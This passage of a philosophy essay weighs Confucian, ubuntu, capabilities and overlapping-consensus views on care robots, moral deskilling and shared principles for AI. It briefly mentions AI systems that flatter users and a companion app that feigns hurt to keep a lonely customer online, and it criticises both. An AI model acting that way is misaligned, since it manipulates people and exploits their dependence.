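Metz notes that scholars have only recently learned how much classical Confucianism resembles the relational side of African ethics. The central Confucian virtue is *ren*, which translators render as humaneness, benevolence or simply humanity. Confucius once explained it as loving people. A child first learns it at home, as a son or a younger sister, and gradually extends it to others. The philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont read Confucius as saying that a person consists of these roles, with no separate self underneath. On this reading, a man who outlives all his children, friends and colleagues has lost part of himself.

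People learn to care for others by doing it. Someone who has sat with many sick relatives, for example, learns when to talk and when to keep quiet. Mencius, the most influential of Confucius's early followers, argued that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity. He called this feeling the sprout of *ren*. People cultivate it in large part through *li*, the rites and everyday courtesies that govern how to greet a guest or mourn a parent.

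Two passages in the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, apply closely to the robot. In one, a disciple asks about duty to parents, and Confucius complains that people think it means feeding them. People feed dogs and horses too, he says, so feeding parents without respect is no different. In the other, he says that if he does not take part in a sacrifice himself, it is as if he had not sacrificed. Some duties, then, cannot be delegated, however competent the substitute, because part of their point is that a particular person does them.

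### Gaita and the nun

The Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita offers a secular account in *A Common Humanity* (1999). At seventeen he worked on a psychiatric hospital ward for patients whom the doctors considered incurable. Many had no visitors, and some staff treated them with contempt. A few psychiatrists, whom Gaita admired, insisted on the patients' inalienable dignity and worked to improve their conditions. Then a nun visited the ward. She spoke and moved among the patients without condescension, which made Gaita realise that he and the psychiatrists he admired had been condescending. They had sincerely called the patients their equals without fully believing it.

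Gaita does not share the nun's religion, and he doesn't think he needs it to see what she showed him. He doubts that pointing to a property such as reason could show the same thing, because the psychiatrists could have listed every property the patients had and still looked down on them. He thinks that when people talk of dignity or of ends in themselves, they are trying to capture something they learn mainly from love like hers.

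His other important example is a woman he calls M, who was grieving for her own child. She watched a documentary in which Vietnamese mothers mourned children killed in the war, and remarked that it was different for them, because they could simply have more. M knew that these women were human and in pain, but she could not imagine that a dead child might be as irreplaceable to them as hers was to her. Gaita thinks much racism works this way, by denying that other people's lives have the depth of one's own.

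McCarthy would have asked how anyone could test this. The patients' equality does not follow from the nun's manner, and a different visitor might have found her sentimental. But living among Vietnamese families or reading their letters could correct M's mistake. Gaita's account is more useful for identifying a failure to recognise someone's humanity than for proving to a sceptic that there is anything to recognise.

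### The robot on the kitchen table

These views give little reason to object if the robot reminds the bus driver about his pills and dials his daughter's number when he asks, but they all give reason to object if she starts skipping Sundays with him because he seems happy enough. *Antiqua et Nova* warned against this kind of replacement. Metz would say that she owes him more than contentment, because respecting his capacity for relationships means sometimes being in one with him, which a tool cannot do for her. Both objections would hold even if he enjoyed the robot's company more than hers.

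A Confucian would worry at least as much about the daughter. She is like someone who sends a substitute to a sacrifice, and she is losing the practice that would make her good at caring for her father. He also loses his role as the person who gave her advice about her car. He can't really be a father to a machine, and a cheerful robot could easily conceal that loss.

Gaita would ask how she came to think the arrangement was acceptable. If she would find it unbearable to have only a machine for company but thinks it is enough for her father at his age, she is making a kinder version of M's mistake. But she may not think that. She may be exhausted by two jobs and ashamed of the empty Sundays, in which case she sees her father clearly and Gaita has less to hold against her.

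The verdicts change if the bus driver has no daughter. The robot then takes no child's place, so the Confucian objection to delegation mostly disappears. But Mencius also names old people without spouses or children among the most destitute, and praises King Wen for putting them first when he governed. The blame and the duty to find the driver company therefore shift to the government. Metz reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, because he thinks the state must help people commune with one another. Both views can accept the robot as a stopgap, but not as a reason to close the day centre.

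The stopgap may become permanent for some people but not others. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, describes an "inequality of presence" in automated services, where people with money can usually reach a human and everyone else gets an automated system. If the same happened with care, wealthy old people would have human visitors while poor ones had robots. This would show whose company a society considers worth paying for, as Leo fears, even if nobody treated any particular old person badly.

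The sharpest disagreement is over whether the robot itself has moral standing. *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* argues that ubuntu gives moral standing to Klara, the devoted artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, because of her relationships and helpful character. It contrasts her with Adam, the robot in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, who is sentient and rational but has no close ties to particular people. Adam would count as a person on many Western views but not on this one. *Two Steps Forward*, a reply to a critic, defends putting humans ahead of helpful robots, but a robot that comes second still has moral standing. If this is right, the bus driver has company when he talks to something like Klara, and his daughter has brought someone with moral standing into the home.

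*Antiqua et Nova* rules out relational standing for robots, as does Metz's view of robots as tools. The argument from Klara is strong in her case because Ishiguro lets readers see her loyalty from the inside. A real companion robot's warmth may stop when the subscription lapses. A friend can also leave, but not because a payment failed. Deciding whether a robot has relational standing would therefore require asking who controls the relationship, which its behaviour at home does not reveal. The trials of companion chatbots cannot settle this either, since they measure effects on the user.

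### Whether the group swallows the individual

Suppose the bus driver tells his daughter to stop coming because he has had enough of people and wants his football and his machine. The Confucian scholar Qingjuan Sun objects that Metz's theory tends to deprive people of a right to be alone. Metz admits that the objection has some force, since he thinks people roughly have a duty to come closer to others. He replies that a hermit may be acting wrongly and still have a right not to be forced to stop, and that people may owe friendliness to themselves, which could sometimes mean withdrawing. Under the first reply, the bus driver is protected from interference but is still doing wrong by staying in, which seems harsh when he has spent forty years being polite to passengers.

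Some defenders of ubuntu have given grounds for a more general version of this worry. Metz quotes one writer on public policy who speaks of "the supreme value of society" and puts duties to the community above individual rights. Oyowe (2013) doubts that any ubuntu theory can support individual freedom. As Metz reports the argument, his own theory cannot uphold human rights if it puts community before freedom, and it is no longer communitarian if it puts freedom first. If it treats the two as equal, it has no way to decide between them when they conflict.

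Metz answers that he never weighs freedom against community, because he recognises only one basic value, the dignity people have through their capacity to commune. Coercing an innocent person degrades that capacity, so respecting it includes leaving her free. This answer works well against the crudest kinds of collectivism. A village that beats a dissenter to restore harmony is being unfriendly to someone with dignity, and the harmony does not excuse it. The theory also doesn't require people to be nice to attackers. Metz allows a peacekeeper to shoot men who are trying to kill a woman because of her ethnicity, if he can't protect her otherwise. The drawback is that the theory has moved closer to Kant's, because it centres on an individual capacity.

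Confucianism has its own grounds for dissent. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a disciple asks whether a son who obeys all his father's orders counts as a good son. Confucius is appalled, and replies that a father needs a son who will argue with him when he is about to do wrong. But the right to argue does not remove the burden of care, which in practice has fallen mainly on daughters and daughters-in-law. An ethic of relationships can easily be used to justify asking one tired woman to do more. The answer has to come from within the ethic, because solidarity is owed to her as well. If her brother lives ten minutes from their father and never visits, he is failing both of them, and using a robot to give her a weekend off may be the kindest option.

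A less familiar difficulty concerns people who cannot relate to others in the way the theory values. Metz gives full moral status to those who can by nature both give and receive friendliness, and partial status to those who can only receive it. He gives partial status to people with dementia who can no longer identify with others or show solidarity, though he ranks them above animals with similar abilities because humans can relate to them more fully than to animals. This ranking is hard to accept because it implies that the bus driver could sink to a lower moral status through no act of his own, when he most needs others to protect him. Leo's belief in the image of God avoids the problem. So does Gaita's account, in which the nun saw the patients on his ward as her equals even though they had lost much of what people usually value in one another. Metz could partly avoid it by counting the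 friendships a person has already had, but that would not help someone severely disabled from birth.

Mhlambi's version allows a person to lose personhood by harming the community, which makes it seem more dangerous at first. Wright notes that such a person is still biologically a person and can regain what he lost. The danger depends on whether personhood means good character or a claim to protection. Metz separates the two, so people can say that a cruel man has little ubuntu without concluding that anyone may be cruel to him. Any relational theory that a government might use needs this distinction.

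### Whether praising limits excuses suffering

A critic may ask why anyone should cure illness if it opens people to one another. Religious writers have sometimes praised suffering in ways that made it easier to tolerate, usually when others were the ones suffering. A pope who says that old age and sickness bring people closer could seem to be telling people to be grateful for their ailments.

The good lies in how people respond to the limit, and the right response is usually to relieve it. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a stranger stops because a man is wounded, bandages him and pays for his lodging. He would have misunderstood compassion if he had left the wounds open so that other travellers could show it too. Leo praises technology for improving living conditions, which fits this reading. Nobody should stay ill or lonely to give others an opportunity to care.

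But this answer weakens the case against enhancement. If relieving arthritis is good because arthritis hurts, slowing the ageing that causes it seems good for the same reason, and the argument about limits gives no obvious place to stop. That argument still supports the view that people who can't be cured are worth no less than others. It also counts against removing a person's need for help if the people who used to help would then stop coming, unless someone makes sure they still have reasons to come.

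Metz argues that if genetic changes made some people far more intelligent than the rest, they would find it harder to share a life with everyone else, much as great wealth separates the rich from the poor. This objection to enhancement does not rely on the value of limits. Two critics reply that a state could distribute enhancements equally. Metz thinks it could do so only by compelling parents, which would itself be uncooperative. That conclusion is hasty, because states already compel parents to send their children to school, and few people regard this as an attack on community. Metz concedes in a footnote that he owes his critics an answer about the inequalities that education creates.

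Metz's critics also raise the case of drugs or genetic changes that would make people more caring. Metz says he would not want a wife who stayed with him because of a drug, since he wants her to have chosen him freely. Many people would feel the same about a spouse, though perhaps fewer would object to a treatment that made a violent father gentle. The robot raises a milder form of Metz's worry because it cannot choose to spend the evening with the bus driver, whereas a daughter who drives two hours to see him could have stayed at home. He may reasonably care about that difference even when the robot is better company, and still want the robot switched on when she leaves.

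## Protecting people's capacity to judge, care and choose

Another view holds that AI must not weaken the capacities people need to live well, even when everyone involved is kind and nobody complains. If the bus driver's daughter loses her ability to care for him, for example, she might not notice until he is dying and she has to sit with him.

In *Creating Capabilities*, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2011) builds on work by the economist Amartya Sen to give a detailed account of these capacities. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, so it requires both a developed ability and circumstances that let the person use it. A woman lacks the capability for political speech if she would go to prison for criticising her government, however well she argues, or if she lives in a free country but never learned to think critically. Nussbaum adds that people usually acquire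 such abilities by using them and may lose them if they have no opportunity to do so, which is the starting point for much of the worry about AI.

Having a capability is different from using it. Sen compares a man who is fasting with a man who is starving. Both go without food, but only the first could eat if he chose.

### Ten thresholds

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She selects them by asking which freedoms are so central that a life without them would not be worthy of human dignity. She does not derive the list from human nature, because people are also naturally capable of cruelty, which nobody has a duty to help a child develop.

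Each capability has a threshold, a minimum that a government must secure for every citizen. If someone falls below it, neither money nor more of another capability makes up for the loss. A government that bans a woman's religion wrongs her even if she is rich, healthy and safe. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses this. Justice requires the right to vote but not the freedom to ride without a helmet, even though, as Nussbaum observes in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), a motorcyclist might pay a lot for that freedom while many citizens would pay little for the vote.

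Sometimes a government cannot secure everything at once. In India, for example, poor parents needed their children's wages, but the children also needed to go to school. Nussbaum calls such choices tragic because every option wrongs someone, and she thinks governments should try to remove the need to choose. The state of Kerala did so with flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the lost wages.

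The ten capabilities therefore meet the standard for foundational values, but only up to the threshold. A person whose judgment declines from excellent to adequate has lost something, but on this theory justice guarantees only adequate judgment. Critics of AI who appeal to the list have to show that people are falling below the threshold, or are likely to.

AI most directly affects practical reason, affiliation and control over one's environment. Practical reason is the ability to form a view of what is good and to reflect critically on how to live. A student choosing a career can use an assistant to test her reasons or to avoid forming her own. Affiliation includes showing concern for other people and imagining their situation. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) warns that people who turn to chatbots for comfort may come to see care as a service they consume rather than something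 they do for one another.

Nussbaum thinks practical reason and affiliation are part of all the other capabilities. A government that feeds people well but gives them no say over their own health and diet cares for them as parents care for infants. An AI system that ran a household perfectly could care for its members in the same way. Another capability, control over one's environment, includes property, political participation, and work in which people use their own reason and recognise one another as colleagues. A warehouse worker who spends the day following instructions from an earpiece has a job but lacks that kind of control.

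The same theory supports many uses of AI. Nussbaum holds that people with cognitive disabilities should have the same capabilities as everyone else, and that a surrogate may supply part of an ability they cannot develop alone. A program that helped a man with Down's syndrome understand his tenancy agreement could lift him above the threshold.

### Moral skill and practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor gave the fear of lost practice its name, moral deskilling, which means losing moral judgment because machines have taken over the occasions for using it. Sociologists had already studied how automation devalued the skills of machinists and artisans. Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, extended the idea to character. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

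1. People develop moral skills, such as noticing distress or weighing one duty against another, through repeated practice.
2. Practical wisdom and good character depend on these skills.
3. New technologies can take over the occasions on which people practise them.
4. Market and cultural forces do not at present favour technologies that would build moral skill instead.
5. People are therefore at risk of becoming worse at moral judgment, and society should watch the trend closely and perhaps intervene.

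Vallor presents this as a risk and thinks the same technologies could also strengthen moral skills. Her examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots. She had already argued in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) that the danger remains even if a human supervises an autonomous weapon and can step in. Sigurd Hovd of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, who criticises her account, traces the worry to soldiers' distance from the battlefield, which may keep them from ever developing the moral skills their role demands.

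The first premise fits what researchers say about other skills. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, notes that each act of delegation may be reasonable and efficient even though repeated delegation erodes the skill. It treats this as a relatively easy problem because assessments reveal the decline and teachers can reintroduce practice. Moral skills are harder to monitor. Hospitals test whether a doctor can read a scan, but few test whether she still notices when a patient is too embarrassed to ask a question.

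The third premise is less certain, because machines have not taken over family life or quarrels with neighbours. Brian Patrick Green, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, points out that most of moral life happens in everyday dealings with other people. A judge who leaves bail decisions to a program may still exercise moral judgment in raising her teenagers, but hardly anyone has studied whether this keeps her good at bail decisions. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual papers and narrative reviews, and experiments on delegation address narrower questions. For now, Vallor's conclusion is a reasonable prediction.

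Green compares morality to flying. Airlines use autopilot for the dull stretches and leave take-off and landing to pilots, who must not lose those skills. By analogy, people could automate easy moral decisions and keep the hard ones, but beginners learn on the easy ones. A new magistrate, for example, hears shoplifting cases before stabbings. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that unchecked delegation threatens apprenticeship in this way, because organisations are likely to give AI the tasks that junior staff learn from. It proposes assigning some work to people so that they learn, and withdrawing AI's help as they improve.

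### A judge with a better program

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 bail applications a year (the figures here are invented). Working alone, she gets 200 wrong, while a program gets 120 wrong. When she starts reviewing the program's recommendations, her judgment is sharp. She corrects 60 of its mistakes and wrongly overrules it 20 times, so together they get 80 wrong, fewer than either does alone.

But she agrees with the program in 920 of 1,000 cases, and after some years she mostly just approves its output. She then corrects only 10 of its mistakes and still wrongly overrules it 20 times. The total rises to 130 mistakes, and the court would make fewer without her. A reviewer helps only while she corrects more mistakes than she adds, so a loss of skill can remove the case for human oversight even if the program never improves. She would still take the blame for the program's errors. *What if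 AI systems weren't chatbots?* uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations like this, in which the user is held responsible for a system that seems to act for itself.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) doubts that every application has one right answer, as the arithmetic assumes. He criticises *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, for treating bail mainly as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. A judge may also consider how serious the charge is and what detention would mean for the accused's children. These values can't be measured on a common scale, so two judges can reach different decisions without either being mistaken. Some of the inconsistency that a program would remove is therefore harmless. Tasioulas grants that courts also have reason to treat like cases alike, but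 he offers no formula for balancing consistency against judges' discretion.

He also argues that how a court reaches a decision can matter even when there is a single right answer. A patient with a suspected tumour wants an accurate diagnosis and has little reason to care whether it comes from a doctor or a program. A criminal sentence is different because the rule of law includes an ideal of reciprocity among citizens. The person who sends someone to prison should share in human solidarity with the prisoner, answer for the decision and give reasons the prisoner can understand. A robot judge might be less biased than a human and still fail to do these things.

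This shows that procedure has value, but not how much. A man whom the human judge wrongly jails may feel that he has lost a great deal for the sake of reciprocity. If the choice were between the judge alone and the program alone, 80 fewer mistakes a year would be a strong argument for the program. Tasioulas has a better case for the third arrangement, in which the judge uses the program and stays good enough to correct it. The court then gets the fewest mistakes and a person who answers for them, but it has to pay for the practice that maintains her skill.

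She could, for example, decide every fifth application before seeing the recommendation. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) recommends giving experienced workers time to review borderline results, and recording where people corrected the system. It also warns against preserving effort for its own sake, because needless paperwork is hardest for people with little time or money. The judge can stay good at judging without calculating release dates by hand.

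Tasioulas extends the point from courts to people's lives as a whole. He thinks people live well largely by taking part in worthwhile activities, so a government could not give them good lives just by making them content with a happiness drug in the water supply. Whether the benefits of automation could compensate people for losing their jobs depends, he says, on whether art, friendship, play or religion could give them what work did. If not, a basic income would hardly be enough.

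### Training AI to support flourishing

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) call for AI that remains safe and also supports human flourishing. They argue that alignment research, which tries to make AI act in line with human intentions, has concentrated on preventing harm. A model can obey every safety rule and still flatter its users or leave them dependent on it. The group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity.

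Laukkonen and colleagues propose changes at each stage of an AI assistant's development. Developers would first write tests for the qualities they want to encourage. They would then select training text that includes more considerate conversation and more ethical thought from different cultures. Later they would reward traits such as honesty individually, and use records of long relationships with users to teach the assistant when to disagree, defer or step back. Memory would help the assistant tell a user's settled goals from passing impulses. The researchers compare the resulting assistant to a good lawyer, who knows more than her client but leaves the final choice to him.

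Their most useful idea for preventing deskilling is to judge an assistant by whether it helps someone finish a task and also builds the skill to do it alone or supervise it expertly. For example, an assistant might ask a man writing to his estranged brother what he wants to say before offering a draft. Thumbs-up ratings would not capture the benefit to his skill, because he might prefer an instant letter. The group concedes that existing tests of flourishing mostly score single answers, and it calls for long-term studies of whether an assistant builds people's skills or makes them dependent on it. The paper is a research agenda, so it cannot show that the training would work.

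Traditions disagree about what flourishing is. Aristotle saw it as virtuous activity, Confucians emphasise harmony and obligation, and Buddhists seek freedom from craving. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest starting from goods that many cultures value, such as safety, relationships and the ability to make sense of one's life, instead of choosing between traditions. They acknowledge that not everyone accepts even these goods, and that some traditions rank them below collective stability or authority. They say that where values directly conflict, designers must make a moral choice and cannot do so from a neutral position.

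Laukkonen and colleagues favour values that leave room for liberty and disagreement, and they want to spread authority widely. Communities would write their own modules to run on top of shared models. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and members of a group could leave and write a different module. The paper is candid about this preference, but people who rank obedience above choice will rightly see the arrangement as liberal. It could also let parents buy a package that teaches a child never to question them, although Nussbaum regards destroying a child's capabilities as especially grave. And if users often prefer flattery to truth, as the paper says, flattering packages may sell best.

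### When a tool does the job better

Losing a skill often does no harm. Green observes that few people in rich countries could now run a subsistence farm, and he calls this partly a good thing because it has freed them for other work. Many of the skills AI replaces will be ones that, like long division, don't need protecting as central human capacities.

One answer is that tools fail. Nussbaum agrees with Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit that people need to be able to count on their capabilities in the future. She describes an Indian woman who depended on a loan from her brothers and could never feel secure, because they might demand the money back. Someone who can't make a decision without an AI subscription is in a similar position. But this answer is limited, because a second program could back up the first, just as hospitals keep spare generators.

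The judge's case suggests a stronger answer. People can check a calculator by counting, but to check whether a program's bail decisions are fair, they need the kind of judgment the program is replacing. If they lose that judgment, they can't tell whether the program still does the job better. The standard they measure the program against may also be wrong. As Nussbaum notes, for centuries people did not understand that a wife's right to refuse her husband sex was crucial to her bodily integrity. A program advising courts then could have matched the best legal opinion and repeated the same mistake. People corrected that mistake by arguing about what the law was for.

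The objection therefore holds for skills that serve an agreed purpose and whose results can be checked in some other way, but not for the skills people use to decide which purposes are worth having.

### Choosing to give a capacity up

Suppose an accountant lets an AI assistant decide what she reads, how she votes and what she says to her sister, and she is happy with the results. Protecting her capacity to make these choices herself may seem paternalistic if she is glad to lose it.

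Nussbaum replies that governments should protect capabilities and leave people free not to use them. The American Amish, for example, believe it is wrong to take part in politics but endorse the right to vote. On this view, the accountant may delegate as much as she likes, provided she could stop. But disuse can destroy a capability. Someone who has not made a hard decision for fifteen years may find that she no longer can, unlike a man who is fasting, who can eat tomorrow. To keep the capability, she may have to use it occasionally, even though Nussbaum wants to leave that choice to her.

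Nussbaum accepts compulsion for children, who must go to school so that they will have choices as adults. Schools can therefore require pupils to work out some arguments without AI. When adults damage their own capabilities, Nussbaum leaves most cases to ordinary politics.

A critic could also say that the accountant's contentment proves little. Nussbaum and Sen emphasise adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to bad circumstances, as when women come to accept second-class status. The idea is sound, but critics can abuse it to dismiss anyone's happiness. In Nussbaum and Sen's central cases, an injustice shaped the preference. A critic of AI should have to point to something comparable, such as an app that punishes people for leaving or an employer who allows no time to think. Situational disempowerment, in which someone makes a particular value judgment that is not her own,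 is a separate problem and may leave her capacity intact. If the accountant is well informed and has her evenings free, friends may argue with her, but the state has little reason to intervene.

The accountant might also want help resisting her own habits. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that users have authorised from goals that others impose on them. She could tell her assistant not to draft a condolence letter until she has tried to write it herself. If it later declines to write one, it is following a rule she set and can cancel. They leave open when, if ever, an assistant should resist a user who has set no such rule.

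None of this rules out requiring the judge to practise her skills. The rule is not paternalistic, because it exists to protect defendants, who never agreed to let those skills decline. The same reasoning applies to doctors and army officers. It applies less strongly to voters. Their carelessness affects everyone, but a government could hardly force them to deliberate without doing worse harm.

### Spending the freed time on judgment

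A recent reply to Vallor's worry is that delegating some decisions to AI can leave people more time and energy for the decisions that need them. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. They advise people to rely on a system whose workings are hidden from them only if they would otherwise run out of judgment before making all the decisions that matter. For example, a commander under attack on several fronts might let a system intercept missiles so that she can think about everything else.

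Wood and Rebera imagine a meter that runs from 100 down to 0. Someone who has delegated part of her work should end the day close to 0, and if she has plenty left, she delegated too much. Under this rule, delegation remains the exception, and people who lose some technical skills may gain humanistic ones, such as self-knowledge and practical wisdom. Wood and Rebera admit they have no sure remedy if people always delegate the same task first, since that skill could still decay.

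The meter is a poor guide for a court. A judge who ends each day near 0 is close to exhausted when she hears the last defendant, and Wood and Rebera themselves say that people whose judgment is depleted overlook information. She would do better to delegate a little more and keep some of her capacity for judgment in reserve.

The paper argues for its proposal without testing it, and the proposal depends on three assumptions. The first is that users can tell how much judgment they have left. This may be hardest for those with the least, though in the army a superior can take the decision away from them. The second is that users will spend the time they save on careful thought. If a program saves the judge two hours a day, the court may give her more cases instead. The third is that practice in deciding when to trust a program improves other kinds of judgment, but it may not make the judge any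 better at reading a frightened defendant.

A good test would follow judges for several years. A court system could randomly assign some to work without the program, some to use it with their usual caseload, and some to use it with time set aside for difficult cases. All of them would then decide a set of hard cases without the program, and assessors who did not know which group each judge was in would grade the reasoning. The reply would gain support if the judges given extra time did at least as well as those who had never used the program. If they did no better than the judges who used it without extra time, courts would have reason to keep the program out of some cases.

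## Shared protections without a shared foundation

Kant, Leo XIV, Metz and Nussbaum could all condemn a companion app that sounds hurt to keep a lonely customer online, though each would give a different reason. Many people think this is enough agreement to settle what to protect, without any government or company having to decide whose reasons are right.

### Drafting the Universal Declaration

The usual model for such an agreement is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When the United Nations created a Commission on Human Rights in 1946, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, nobody had settled which principles a worldwide declaration should start from. Julian Huxley, the first head of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, decided to ask people. In The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), the anthropologist Mark Goodale recounts that UNESCO sent between 150 and 170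 questionnaires in March and April 1947 and received about sixty replies. Gandhi wrote that he had learned from his mother that rights come from duties well done. The philosopher Lo Chung-Shu wrote that Chinese thinkers had seldom discussed rights as such, but had long accepted that a people may overthrow an oppressive ruler. The English critic Herbert Read doubted that the words could be used in different countries without misunderstanding.

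A committee of experts drew conclusions from the replies and sent its conclusions to the Commission. Most of the Commission's members apparently did not know about the survey, although UNESCO told them it had been in continuous contact with the UN's human rights staff. They voted 8 to 4 not to distribute the report. Decades later, some scholars cited the survey as proof that every culture already contains the principles of human rights. Goodale, in *Letters to the Contrary*, considers this implausible. He found 22 more replies in the archives, along with several refusals to take part. In any case, sixty people picked by UNESCO could hardly represent the world's cultures.

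The most famous remark about this kind of agreement comes from Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who introduced the volume of survey replies that UNESCO published in 1949. He described a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain cared about the reasons for the rights and believed his own were correct, but he thought people with incompatible theories could still reach the same practical conclusions.

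According to *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (Pallares Yabur, 2018), Maritain had only a brief formal part in the drafting. It was the delegates who left out the reasons, and P. C. Chang, the Chinese vice-chair of the Commission, did more of this than most. In 1948 the delegates argued about whether Article 1 should name God or nature as the source of human reason and conscience. Chang reminded them that China's large population had traditions unlike those of the Christian West, and asked them to name neither. He said believers could still find God in the statement that all human beings are born free and equal, and everyone else could accept it too. He had also wanted the article to mention *ren*, which he translated literally as "two-man-mindedness", alongside reason. The drafters wrote "conscience", which doesn't fully capture *ren*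 because a person can consult her conscience without thinking of anyone else.

Forty-eight states voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948. None voted against it, and eight abstained, including South Africa, whose new government was introducing apartheid. Most of Africa and much of Asia had no vote, because European governments still ruled them.

Anthropologists had already objected. Melville Herskovits had answered UNESCO's survey, and a revised version of his answer went to the Commission as the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947). He argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, and concluded that "respect for individual differences entails a respect for cultural differences". He asked how one declaration could apply to all human beings without simply exporting the values of Western Europe and America.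 He had good reason to ask, because colonial governments had often justified their rule by claiming to bring better values. But his argument starts from respect for the individual, which is a universal principle. If cultures deserve respect because individuals need them, a culture that oppresses some of its members has a weaker claim to respect.

The American Anthropological Association partly reversed its position in June 1999, when its members adopted the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999) and committed their profession to human rights. The members still based their approach on "respect for concrete human differences", which they contrasted with the "abstract legal uniformity" of the West. The association's human rights committee later quoted these words with approval in the *Third AAA Declaration on Human Rights* (2015).

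### Agreeing on norms and disagreeing about reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls developed a theory of how people can agree on principles without agreeing on the reasons for them. He argued that free people who reason carefully will still disagree about religion and the good life, which he called the fact of reasonable pluralism. A government that based its laws on a single outlook would therefore have to keep coercing reasonable people. Rawls instead proposed an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for a limited subject, such as a constitution, each for reasons found in their own outlook.

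Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. In sixteenth-century Europe, Catholics and Protestants often tolerated each other only where neither side could win. In an overlapping consensus, each side would keep to the terms even after gaining the upper hand, because it accepts them on moral grounds. By the same test, an AI company that supports a ban on manipulative companion apps only while its rivals make better ones has agreed to a truce.

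The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor extended the idea to relations between civilisations. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996), he imagined countries and religious communities agreeing on norms of conduct while each justified them from its own beliefs about God and human nature. His example was a reform movement among Thai Buddhists. A Western liberal may defend democracy and individual rights by appealing to each person's dignity. The Thai reformers started from the Buddhist commitment to nonviolence and the belief that people must each seek enlightenment for themselves. They concluded that nonviolence requires respecting other people's autonomy and coercing them as little as possible, which brings them close to the liberal's norms.

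Other Buddhists are less comfortable with rights. Fleming, in *The Purification of the Mind and the Encounter with Those who Suffer*, discusses Buddhist critiques, particularly that of the Thai monk Prayudh Payutto, who saw rights as a product of Western conflict and thought they leave people's motives unchanged. Taylor himself expected people to go beyond a bare list of norms. He thought a lasting consensus needs some sympathy for the other side's outlook, because parties who find each other's reasons baffling will soon quarrel about what the norms require.

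Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, described the overlap as thin morality. In 1989 he watched marchers in Prague on television carrying signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew little about Czech life but understood at once that they wanted officials to stop lying and the police to stop making arbitrary arrests. If the marchers had been arguing about how to pay for hospitals, they would have drawn on a thick morality full of local history, and he might have disagreed with them. Walzer argued that people learn a thick morality first and notice in a crisis the thin part they share with strangers, rather than starting with thin principles and adding local detail. On this account, the thin part is too small to live by, and nobody could understand it without having learned a thick morality.

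### Principles for a technology that crosses borders

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied this reasoning to AI. He argued that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, and stop looking for the true moral theory to program into machines. Even if they found that theory, he said, they could not persuade everyone of it by evidence and argument, so they would be imposing it. He thought this could become a form of domination if the technology were powerful enough.

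Gabriel looks for a global consensus on principles for AI because he thinks it is not enough to follow the principles of justice in each society where people use the system. He argues that some societies widely support oppressive practices, that groups with decent principles still come into conflict with one another, and that AI may be hard to divide by country, as the internet has been. He thinks human rights are the best candidate for a consensus because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all found grounds for them. Finding out how far ordinary people share those values requires surveys and fieldwork.

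Gabriel acknowledges that the right not to suffer violence, which nearly everyone accepts, leaves most decisions open. Rights to goods such as health care would give designers more guidance but have less support. An assistant that respects the right against violence would not help a man track down his former wife, but that right does not settle how the assistant should answer a daughter who wants to visit her father less often.

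He also considers voting, which could give principles legitimacy as well as a justification, and Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. He suggests that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and subject to human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. Google DeepMind (2023) later found that people who reasoned this way were more likely to choose an AI assistant that helped the most disadvantaged. This supports his guess about distribution, but it does not show that people would choose the same way once they knew how much they stood to lose.

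Several of his colleagues think the search for agreed values is a mistake. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would agree on a single ethics, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. This assumption underlies a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that AI should pursue what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Leibo and colleagues point to disagreements that have persisted despite more education, information and freedom. They would rather ask how people can live together, and their answer is courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. For example, opposing parties can pass a budget without sharing values, as long as they follow the legislature's rules.

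They propose four principles for designing AI. A system should fit its behavior to its setting, because a joke that suits a comedy writer's assistant does not suit a company's technical helpdesk. Communities should be able to shape the rules of the systems they use. Systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. And users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority, so that no one group controls the rest. A single company could still supply the underlying model with basic safety rules built in.

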